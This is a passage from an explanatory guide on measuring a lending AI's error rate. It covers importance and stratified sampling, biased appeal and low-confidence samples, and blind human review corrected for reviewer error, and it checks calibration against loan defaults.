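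w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. New items that have no score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that they stay in the sampling frame.

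The risk score affects only an item's chance of selection. A language model then labels each sampled item, and people check some of its labels. For each policy, Pinterest calculates the estimate by dividing the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items. Pinterest also stores each sampled item's views in every segment, so it can use the same daily sample to make separate estimates by country or age of content. A lender could do the same with regions or loan types, although an estimate for a small region would still be based on few reviews.

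In three policy areas, adding the risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. The company keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check its production estimates. But Dobi and colleagues also describe a simulation that others can repeat. It uses 300,000 invented items, about 0.5% of which break the rules, and 10,000 draws per sample. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items broke the rules, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violating items.

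Pinterest also tracks the effective sample size, which shows how much precision the uneven weights cost. If aᵢ is the weight of case i, it is

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ².

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of reviews. For the lender's 500 reviews chosen by Neyman allocation it is 396, even though they are as precise as 740 reviews chosen by simple random sampling. The formula includes the precision lost to uneven weights but not the precision gained by putting more reviews where the errors are. A low value can therefore reveal extreme weights, but the lender shouldn't use the formula to choose between designs.

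The effective sample size can also fail to show that the risk scores have become less accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the interval grew 63% wider. The effective sample size still rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the draws. The share of violating items in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest monitors that share too, as a warning sign. It also flags days when a few heavily weighted items largely determine the estimate. When it updates the safety models behind the scores, it calculates the estimate with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within sampling error.

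### Stratified importance sampling

The last design combines strata with risk scores. The lender fixes the number of reviews in each stratum, then picks cases within it according to risk. The estimate is

p̂ = Σₕ Wₕ × (1/nₕ) × Σᵢ zᵢ/(Nₕqᵢ),

where Nₕ is the number of decisions in the stratum and qᵢ is the chance that a single draw from it picks case i. In the borderline stratum of 2,000, an ordinary draw picks each case with a chance of 1 in 2,000. If a risky case has a chance of 1 in 1,000 instead, an error there counts half as much.

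Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon tested this method on six datasets. They already knew the correct label for every case, so they could draw hundreds of samples with each design and measure the error of the estimates. They compared designs by relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the design. A value of 2 means the design is as accurate as a simple random sample roughly twice the size, and a value below 1 means it is less accurate than one of the same size. On this scale, the lender's proportional sample would score 1.08 and its Neyman sample 1.48.

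| Dataset | Error rate | Reviews | Stratified | Importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| MNIST (digit images) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR10 (photos) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
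| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Gains were largest where errors were rarest. Plain importance sampling did slightly better than the combined method on CIFAR10 with 750 reviews and on the proprietary data with 2,500. It also outperformed the combined method on Digits with 80 reviews, 3.44 to 2.20.

The credit default dataset is the closest to the lender's business, but the evidence from it is weak. It covers 30,000 credit card clients, and an error is a wrong prediction about who defaulted, so a real lender would have to wait to see who defaults before labeling errors. The detailed results don't support Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's description of the improvement as consistent. The combined method scored 1.42 with 500 reviews, but 0.93 with 300, 0.87 with 600, 0.96 with 1,200 and 0.98 with 2,000. The average across all eight sample sizes is about 1.1. Each score has a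 standard error of 0.10 to 0.18, so the true gain may be close to nothing.

They also prove when the combined method beats plain importance sampling. The proof assumes that the average weighted result in each stratum equals that stratum's error rate, which is true only if the risk scores give each stratum the same share of draws as its share of cases. Risk scores usually direct extra draws to strata with many errors, and setting each stratum's draws in proportion to its size loses that advantage. For the lender, proportional allocation would give only 100 borderline reviews, instead of the 219 under Neyman allocation.

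For a lender with an error rate of about 4% and three groups that differ this much, Neyman allocation with a minimum sample from each stratum is a good starting point. The results are easy to explain and use only three different weights. Individual risk scores become more attractive when the error rate is well below 1%.

### Complaints, appeals and low-confidence queues

Many organisations already have people review some of the AI's decisions when an applicant complains or the system reports low confidence. These reviews help correct individual mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate the AI's error rate, because nobody knows how likely each decision was to be reviewed.

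Suppose 100 of the lender's 4,000 rejected applicants appeal, and 30 of them were wrongly rejected. Then 30% of appeals succeed, and successful appeals make up 0.75% of all rejections, but neither figure matches the true wrongful rejection rate of 7.25%. The other 260 wrongly rejected applicants never appealed, perhaps because they assumed the decision was right, and the 120 wrongly approved applicants had no reason to complain. If the lender adds an appeal button to its website, successful appeals may double even though the system hasn't changed. Dobi and colleagues found that, across Pinterest's policies, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to violating content.

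Unlike a complaints file, a queue of low-confidence cases has a known selection rule, but that rule excludes all confident decisions. If the lender reviewed only borderline cases, it would find an error rate of 15% and miss the 110 errors in the other two groups. If an update then made the system misread a new payslip format and confidently reject 200 qualified applicants, the true error rate would rise from 4.1% to 6.1%, but the error rate in the queue would stay at 15%.

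An audit of a CV-ranking tool shows how unrepresentative uncertain cases can be. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) studied software that AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic vacancies, offers to hiring committees. The committee labels a few CVs as relevant or not, and the tool reorders the rest. The study simulated four ways of choosing which CVs to label: sampling uniformly at random, sampling randomly within strata, picking the CVs whose predicted relevance was least certain, and alternating between the highest- and lowest-scoring CVs. Each simulation ran 20 times on a pool of 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant.

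After 120 labels, the most-uncertain method had picked only 22 relevant CVs on average, while each of the others had picked about 60. Anyone who treated the most-uncertain method's 120 CVs as a fair sample would conclude that 18% of the pool was relevant, when the true figure was 50%. The study measured how much of the pool the committee had to read to find 95% of the relevant CVs, counting the labelled ones, and wasn't designed to estimate error rates. The committee had to read 82% of the pool with the most-uncertain method, 69% with random labels and 65% without any labels.

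Mohammadi and colleagues explain the extra reading with simple arithmetic. To reach 95% of the 150 relevant CVs, the committee has to find 143. If the first 120 readings turn up only 22, it needs at least 121 more readings, or 241 in total, however good the ranking is. But the most-uncertain method missed none of the relevant CVs in the test set, while random labelling missed 3% to 4% of them. It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to real applications, because the CVs were synthetic and written for a single vacancy.

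The tool now suggests CVs from four score bands in rotation, drawing from the two middle bands twice as often as the others. This gives a better spread of labels, but the rule is deterministic. To get an error rate from such a scheme, an organisation would have to pick CVs at random within each band and record the probability of selecting each one.

The lender can keep its queue and still get a valid error rate. It could review the 300 least confident cases, which might contain 75 errors, and add a random sample of 200 from the other 9,700. To estimate the overall rate, it would count each error in the queue once, because those cases have an inclusion probability of 1, and each error in the random sample 48.5 times. The lender would find about 82 errors a month to correct, compared with about 20 in a simple random sample of 500, but the margin of error on the overall rate would widen from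 1.7 to about 2.5 percentage points.

This calculation works only if the lender fixes the rule for entering the queue before it draws the random sample. Appeals make this difficult because they arrive weeks later. The simplest solution is to draw the random sample from the full list of 10,000 and calculate the error rate from that sample alone. If a sampled applicant later appeals, the case stays in the sample.

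### How benefit programmes sample grants and denials

States must take part in the American unemployment insurance audits, as O'Rourke notes, so a state with poor results can't drop out. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets out the procedures for the year that ended in June 2025. A state normally samples nine payments a week, or seven in the ten smallest states, plus three denials of each type: monetary (the worker earned too little in the past), separation (the reason the job ended) and nonseparation (other reasons, such as not being available for work).

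When the weekly sample size is fixed, a claim decided in a busy week is less likely to be selected. States therefore record how many payments and denials each week's sample came from, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*, and weight the results accordingly. If reviewers complete only one case in a week, the department merges that week with another, because a single case can't show how much results vary.

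The annual target of 150 denials of each type applies even when one type is far more common than another. This works for estimating a separate error rate for each type, but an overall rate has to be weighted by how many denials each type has. In a specimen report for an unnamed state, 11.55% of 24,304 monetary denials, 0.76% of 29,674 separation denials and 11.78% of 63,255 nonseparation denials were improper. Pooling the 391 completed reviews gives an overall rate of about 8.0%, while weighting gives 8.9%. The pooled rate is too low here because the most common type also has the highest error rate.

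The U.S. Department of Labor also reports an adjusted rate, which leaves out wrongful denials that the agency corrected or the worker overturned on appeal before the audit ended. In the specimen, this lowers the monetary rate only from 11.55% to 10.55%. A lender that offers appeals could report both rates, using the unadjusted one to measure how well the system works and the adjusted one to show how many people still had no remedy when the review ended.

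States must complete at least 98% of the sampled cases by a fixed date. Reviewers may leave the difficult files unfinished, and replacing those with easier ones would bias the result. The department adds a warning to a state's figures if the state missed the target or skipped weeks, or if the size of its sampling frame differs too much from totals it reported elsewhere. The lender could print similar warnings beside its monthly error rate.

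SNAP's national figures need weights too. A table dated 13 August 2026 from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS, 2026) appears to show a national error rate, as reported by states, of 9.58% so far in fiscal 2026 for households that received benefits. The state figures are unweighted, while the national total weights each state by its caseload. Without those weights, the District of Columbia, at 19.73%, would affect the national average as much as California, which is at 9.76% and has many times more recipients.

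Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, saves work by rotating its audits. Contractors audit a third of the states each year, and the national error rate combines the three most recent rounds, according to KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program*. The 2025 rate was based on about 48,000 claims and payments. A lender with many branches could rotate its reviews in the same way and examine each branch more thoroughly. But if a new scanner started to garble payslips the month after a branch's review, the lender might not find out until the next round, so it would still need a small random sample from every branch each month.

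## How to run the human review and correct for reviewer error

Once the lender has drawn its 500 decisions, reviewers have to work out what each recommendation should have been. People who see an AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, and people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. The lender can avoid both problems with a blind review, which hides the recommendation and the outcome from reviewers. Blind reviewers still make mistakes, so the lender has to measure how often they do and adjust its estimate of the AI's error rate accordingly.

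### A blind review, step by step

The lender first saves the file as it stood when the AI made its recommendation, along with the credit policy in force that day. The file should include the applicant's original documents as well as the figures the system extracted from them. If the system read a monthly income of $3,200 as $2,300, a reviewer who sees only the extracted figure will agree that the applicant earned too little.

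Next, the lender hides the recommendation, the predicted risk, the loan officer's action and everything that happened later. A reviewer can still infer from a signed loan agreement in the file that the lender approved the loan, or from a batch labelled "borderline" that the AI was close to deciding the other way. The lender should therefore remove later documents and mix files from all strata in random order.

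The reviewer then applies the policy and records one of three verdicts: approve, reject, or "the policy does not settle this case". The reviewer judges what the policy requires, not whether the applicant will repay. Each verdict needs a short reason that names the relevant rule and facts. The software locks the verdict before the reviewer sees anything else.

The lender reveals the AI's recommendation only after the reviewer has given a verdict. If the two differ, a second person adjudicates, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. The lender keeps the reviewer's original verdict, even if the adjudicator rejects it, to measure the reviewer's accuracy. The lender should also send the adjudicator a few randomly chosen files on which the reviewer and the AI agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

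Many organisations use a simpler method, in which the reviewer opens a file marked "Recommendation: approve" and either confirms or overturns the recommendation. This can correct individual decisions, but it is a poor way to estimate an error rate.

### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

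| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so these gaps probably overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with working unaided. But even the very experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

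People also move towards the machine's answer in experiments with real AI systems. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers produced more than 7,000 labels for subjective tasks, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, its F1 score was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they used labels from unaided workers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. A lender that asks staff to confirm or overturn its system's recommendations, and then counts the overturned ones, is also grading the system against answers the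 system has influenced. The effect should be smaller when staff apply a written credit policy than in a subjective task.

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, compared human reviews of the same video ads with and without AI advice. Their company generates the ads from product pages and uses other AI models to flag suspected faults, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. On 60 ads, the majority verdict of reviewers who saw the flags was that the product was wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the ads without flags marked 26% on average. One of them had reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the flags and 19% without.

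Here the advice consisted of suspected faults, so it increased the number of faults reported. Nobody knows how many of the extra marks were right. The flags may have helped reviewers see real problems. When several reviewers saw the same scene, 90% of the problems the AI hadn't flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of those it had. But reviewers may also have trusted the flags too much. They accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, while only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. That set probably contained fewer faults, which would explain some of the difference.

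Neither of these studies found that showing reviewers the AI's answer saves time, which is the usual argument for doing it. In the study by Agarwaal and colleagues, the median review took 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without, perhaps partly because reviewers had to vote on every flag.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which errors people miss when they check an AI's answer. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers planted errors like those real language models had made. Workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to recognise. Most of the lender's decision errors are of this last type, since a reviewer has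 to apply the credit policy to find them. Every group saw the AI's suggested figures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of anchoring on those figures from the difficulty of the task.

In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A screen that asks for a reason only when the reviewer overturns a recommendation creates the same incentive to agree. Blind review avoids this because every verdict takes the same amount of work. The study also found that a bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and that people with favourable views of AI missed more errors.

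Suppose the lender's reviewers see each recommendation before judging the case and overturn half of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of about 2%, half the true rate of 4.1%.

### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average, although in one pair the difference was near zero. When the last eight students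 were asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still rated successful decisions higher.

A reviewer who knows less than the decision-maker did can reasonably consider the outcome. A surprising death, for example, may indicate that the physician ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for considering the outcome by telling the students that they had all the relevant information. The lender's frozen file similarly gives the reviewer everything the system had, so a later default is not evidence of whether the recommendation followed the policy.

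In another of their experiments, people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 scored 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Ratings also depended on the result of the option not taken. Choosing the certain $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A reviewer who learns that a rejected applicant repaid a loan from another bank might likewise judge the rejection more harshly.

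Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, as a loan reviewer would. Average ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 standard deviations in one condition and 1.1 in the other, depending on whether the patient or the physician made the decision. The original effects were smaller, probably because the students saw both versions and many repeated their earlier answers. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count, so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is not enough.

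Professionals show the same bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury became permanent and rose by 28 points when it became temporary. The anesthesiologists judged care by their own idea of reasonable practice, so a detailed written standard might reduce the effect.

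A commentary published by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends hiding the patient's outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes. For the lender, this means reviewers shouldn't start from a list of defaults and look for what went wrong.

### How well reviewers agree

The lender can check how consistent its reviewers are by giving the same files to two people who don't see each other's verdicts. In the examples from here on, the 500 files are a simple random sample, and a reviewer "disputes" a recommendation if the blind verdict differs from it. Suppose each reviewer disputes 90% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will dispute about 17 recommendations, exactly one will dispute about 22, and both will accept about 461.

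The reviewers agree on 96% of the files. That sounds impressive, but two people who each disputed a random 4% of recommendations without reading the files would agree on 92%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each reviewer disputes. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Each reviewer disputes 5.6% of recommendations, so pₑ is 0.056² + 0.944², or about 0.89, and kappa is 0.58.

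Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are. The table shows results for the same two reviewers working equally well on three sets of files.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (clear approvals) | 96% | 0.27 |
| 4.1% (all decisions) | 96% | 0.58 |
| 50% (a specially prepared test) | 89% | 0.78 |

When few recommendations are wrong, the reviewers' occasional false disputes make up a large share of all disputes, and two reviewers rarely make the same false dispute. A manager who required a kappa of 0.6 would fail these reviewers on the monthly sample and pass them on the test. In the study of video ads, kappa was 0.80 for which scenes to replace, 0.61 for faults in the product, 0.26 for the script and 0.11 for the placement of captions. The last two values may be low partly because those problems were rare. Reviewers marked the product as wrong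 in 60% of scenes but marked script and caption problems in only 6% or 7%. Reporting the counts and the share of disputed recommendations that both reviewers disputed, here 17 of 39, is more informative than reporting kappa.

Double review also improves the estimate. If an adjudicator correctly settles the 22 split verdicts, the lender will find almost all of the errors, because two independent reviewers will both miss the same error only about one time in a hundred. Dobi and colleagues report that a majority vote of three human reviewers at Pinterest found about three percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did and made fewer false detections. If the lender can't afford 500 extra reviews, it could double-review only a random part of the sample.

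### Reviewer mistakes and unclear standards

Some disagreements happen because a reviewer made a mistake. If one reviewer overlooked a second payslip, the adjudicator can point to it and the reviewer will normally accept the correction. Other disagreements happen because the standard is unclear. Suppose the policy requires "two years of stable income" and the applicant has worked for the same ski resort for six winters. One reviewer may call that stable and another may not, and both can defend their interpretation. More training in careful reading wouldn't help, because the policy has no rule for seasonal work.

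The lender can tell a reviewer's mistake from an unclear rule by giving a disputed file to several more reviewers, who again work blind. If four out of five give the same answer for the same reason, the fifth probably made a mistake. If they split three to two and cite different readings of the same rule, the rule is probably unclear.

AI models may help find such cases early. In a preregistered test, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers disagreed more with each other on texts where language models also disagreed. The lender could assign several reviewers to files on which models disagree, though this would miss unclear files on which the models agree because they share the same weakness.

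Cases that the policy doesn't settle need their own category. Suppose reviewers dispute 28 of the 500 recommendations, and adjudicators find 16 wrong recommendations, eight reviewer mistakes and four cases of this kind. The lender can report that the error rate is 3.2% if the four count as correct and 4.0% if they count as wrong. The credit committee should then clarify the rule, but the new wording should apply only to later decisions, since the system couldn't have followed it earlier.

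### Seeded cases and reviewer drift

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so the lender needs seeded cases to measure their accuracy. These are files with known answers that the lender mixes in with the others without telling the reviewers. A panel of experienced staff can settle the correct answers for some old files. The lender can create other seeded cases by changing a file, for example by removing one year's proof of income so that a recommendation to approve is no longer correct.

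The lender uses these files to estimate r, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers dispute, and f, the share of correct recommendations that they dispute. When the only possible answers are approve and reject, a blind reviewer disputes a wrong recommendation exactly when they decide the file correctly. So r is the reviewers' accuracy on files that the AI got wrong. Because those files may be harder than most, reviewers' accuracy on routine files is a poor guide to r.

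The choice of seeded cases can change r a lot. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the same workers would have had an r of 82% on a test containing only typing errors and 31% on one containing only errors in applying the definitions. If the lender takes its seeded errors only from past reviews, r will also be too high, because the set contains only errors that some reviewer noticed. It is better to include planted errors of every kind the policy covers, and to leave all seeded files out of the error rate.

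Reviewers' accuracy can also drift. When one reviewer in the study of video ads worked without flags, the share of scenes they marked as wrong fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, and their median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags on screen, the same person had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in the same three groups. This is one person in an exploratory analysis, but it suggests blind review may be harder to sustain. Short sessions are a sensible precaution, and reviewing cases in random order prevents tiredness from affecting one branch or loan type more than others.

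Reviewer drift can look like an improvement in the AI. If the lender's reviewers go from catching 90% of errors to catching 60%, with f still at 2%, the error rate they report falls from 5.6% to 4.4% even though the system hasn't changed. Seeding 50 wrong recommendations each month would reveal a drop this large, since reviewers would catch about 30 instead of 45. A drop to 80%, or 40 out of 50, could easily be chance, so the lender should also look at results over several months.

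### Correcting the error rate

Reviewers' disputes come from two sources. If θ is the true error rate, they correctly dispute a share rθ of all recommendations and wrongly dispute a share f(1 − θ). The reported rate is therefore

reported rate = rθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (r − f)θ.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by r − f gives

θ = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With a true error rate of 4.1%, r = 90% and f = 2%, a single reviewer reports an error rate of 0.9 × 4.1% + 0.02 × 95.9%, or 5.6%. In a sample of 500, that is about 18 real errors and ten false disputes. The correction gives (5.6% − 2%) / 88%, which returns the true rate of 4.1%.

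A reviewer who is right about 98% of correct recommendations thus overstates the error rate by more than a third, because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. The overstatement is larger where errors are rarer. With the same r and f, a true rate of 1% for clear approvals is reported as 2.9%, while a true rate of 15% for borderline cases is reported as 15.2%. Above a true rate of about 17%, missed errors outnumber false disputes, so the reported rate is too low.

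If some files are more likely to be sampled than others, the lender should correct the weighted dispute rate, not the raw share of disputes. Reviewers are probably less accurate on borderline files. If so, the lender should estimate r and f separately for each stratum, correct each stratum's rate and then combine the corrected rates.

The correction makes the interval wider. Dividing by 0.88 magnifies the sampling error, and r and f are themselves estimates. An approximate variance, which Dobi and colleagues also give, is

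Var(θ) ≈ [Var(reported rate) + θ²Var(r) + (1 − θ)²Var(f)] / (r − f)².

Suppose reviewers dispute 45 of 50 wrong seeded recommendations and 3 of 150 correct ones, so r = 90% and f = 2%. The 95% margin of error for the corrected rate of 4.1% is about 3.4 percentage points, twice what it would be with perfect reviewers.

| Information about the reviewers | Margin for 500 reviews |
|---|---|
| Reviewers never make mistakes | 1.7 points |
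| r and f known exactly | 2.3 points |
| 50 wrong and 600 correct seeded cases | 2.6 points |
| 50 wrong and 150 correct seeded cases | 3.4 points |
| 500 wrong and 150 correct seeded cases | 3.4 points |

Adding 450 correct seeded cases helps much more than adding 450 wrong ones, which has almost no effect. When errors are rare, θ² is tiny, so uncertainty about r hardly matters and most of the uncertainty comes from f. Three false disputes in 150 are compatible with an f of up to about 5.7%, which could by itself explain the whole reported rate of 5.6%.

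With so little information about f, the correction barely improves the estimate. The uncorrected rate is typically off by about 1.8 percentage points, mostly because of bias, and the corrected rate by about 1.7, entirely because of chance. The formula can also give a negative rate. If reviewers dispute 1.5% of recommendations and f is 2%, the result is −0.6%, which the lender should report as zero with an upper limit.

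Adjudicating disputes lowers f before any correction is made, and it takes less time than reviewing more seeded cases. At half an hour per file, adjudicating all 28 disputes takes 14 hours, while reviewing another 450 seeded cases takes 225. If the adjudicator removes nine out of ten false disputes and keeps all the real errors, f falls to 0.2% and the reported rate to 3.9%. The remaining gap comes mostly from the two or so errors that the first reviewer missed. The lender must then use values of r and f for the whole process, so seeded cases should go through both review and adjudication.

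### Estimating reviewer accuracy without known answers

If the lender has no files with known answers, or doesn't trust its panel to establish them, it can use a latent-class model to estimate the error rate and the reviewers' accuracy together from the pattern of their verdicts. The model treats whether each recommendation is right or wrong as a hidden (latent) class. The fitted values of θ, r and f are those that best match how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

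Two reviewers aren't enough for one set of files. Their verdicts fall into four combinations, whose shares add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. The model has five unknowns: θ, plus an r and an f for each reviewer. Three reviewers produce eight combinations, which give seven independent shares for seven unknowns. Two reviewers can be enough if they examine two groups of files with different error rates, such as files from two branches. That gives six independent shares for six unknowns, as long as each reviewer has the same r and f in both groups. Borderline cases and clear approvals would be a bad choice of groups because reviewers probably find one harder than the other.

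In the three-reviewer model, the chance that all three dispute a recommendation is

θr₁r₂r₃ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂f₃.

Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a recommendation is wrong, one reviewer's mistake doesn't change the probability that another will make it too. We also have to assume that reviewers dispute wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. Otherwise the model would fit the data equally well with the two classes swapped.

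Conditional independence often fails. Some files are harder than others, and reviewers who attended the same training may misread the same rule. If they can all see the AI's recommendation, they may all follow it even when it is wrong, and the statistical model will then overestimate their accuracy.

Suppose 82 of the month's 410 errors come from a new payslip format that every reviewer misreads. Reviewers dispute these recommendations only 2% of the time, the same rate as for correct ones, and dispute 90% of the other 328 errors. The verdicts are identical to those from a month with 328 errors and reviewers who catch 90% of them. Even with unlimited data, the model would estimate an error rate of 3.3% instead of 4.1% and an r of 90% instead of 72%. It would fit the data perfectly, even if we added a fourth reviewer who also misreads the format.

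To detect these errors, the lender needs evidence that doesn't depend on how reviewers read the payslips, such as employers' confirmation of income. The errors affect only 0.8% of decisions, so a random sample of 100 files would probably contain one or none. Checking a separate sample from each document format would be more likely to expose the problem.

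## Comparing recommendations with loan defaults and hiring results

Reviews can't test the AI's risk predictions, so the lender also has to compare those predictions with repayments. Suppose for now that the lender has accurate records of whether the borrower defaulted within 12 months on each of the 6,000 loans from the example month.

### Joining outcomes to decisions

The lender starts from its loan accounts, finds the application behind each loan, and attaches the predicted probability, model version and recommendation from the day of the decision. It has to use these original predictions because later scores can reflect missed payments. If the lender rescores its customers every month, a borrower who has missed two payments will have a high predicted risk by the time they default. An analyst who joined defaults to the latest scores would overestimate how well the model predicts defaults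 at the time of the decision.

If the lender switches models in the middle of the month, it should test each version separately. The month's total could look right even if the old model underestimated risk by two percentage points and the new one overestimated it by two. The lender can also run the new model on the old applications, but the result means little if the developers trained the new model on repayments from those same loans.

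The European Central Bank has rules for matching predictions with defaults in the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Under the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), a bank takes the customers who were not in default at the start of a one-year period, records their predicted probability of default on that date, and counts how many defaulted during the year. A customer who defaults twice counts once. A customer who moves to a different model during the year still counts under the first one. The bank can test the new model instead only if supervisors approved a material change during the year and the bank's own validation report also uses the new model. Banks separately report "technical defaults", which result from data errors or payment failures rather than a borrower's difficulties.

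The ECB tests the final probability of default, after any manual overrides and safety margins. This doesn't suit the lender, which wants to know whether the model itself is right. A large enough margin could hide a model that underestimates risk, so the lender should test the model's raw prediction.

### Calibration by score band

A model is well calibrated if about 5% of the cases with a predicted probability of 5% have the outcome, and the same is true at every other level. To check this, the lender sorts its loans into bands by predicted risk. The expected number of defaults in a band is the number of loans multiplied by their average predicted risk.

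| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 34 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 114 | 5.7% |
| 7% | 1,000 | 70 | 66 | 6.6% |
| All | 6,000 | 300 | 300 | 5.0% |

The 5% band had 20 more defaults than expected, and the other four bands together had 20 fewer. These differences cancel out in the total, so a lender that looked only at the bottom row would report no prediction error.

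The number of bands is a compromise. With 60 bands of 100 loans, each band would have about five expected defaults, but chance alone would often produce two or eight. With only one or two bands, overestimates and underestimates of risk would cancel out.

Errors in different groups of applicants can also cancel out, so the lender should repeat the table for each region or age group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes an audit of about 497,000 records from public employment in which overall parity hid disparities by age and salary.

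### Discrimination and the area under the ROC curve

In statistics, discrimination means how well a model separates people who default from those who repay. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of defaulters above a given risk score against the share of repayers above it, for every possible score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every defaulter above every repayer has an AUC of 1.

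The lender has 300 defaulters and 5,700 repayers, which makes 1.71 million pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. Each of the 66 defaulters in the 7% band ranks above the 4,766 repayers in lower bands and ties with the 934 in the same band. Ties count as half, so each of these defaulters contributes 4,766 + 467 = 5,233 pairs. The total across all bands is 1,008,000 pairs, so the AUC is 1,008,000 / 1,710,000, or 0.59.

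A low AUC can mean that the borrowers are similar in risk rather than that the model is bad. The lender has outcomes only for people it approved, whose predicted risks all lie between 2% and 7%. Even if each risk band had defaulted at exactly its predicted rate, the AUC would still have been 0.59.

A better comparison is with the same model's AUC on similar borrowers when its developers first validated it. The ECB's test statistic is

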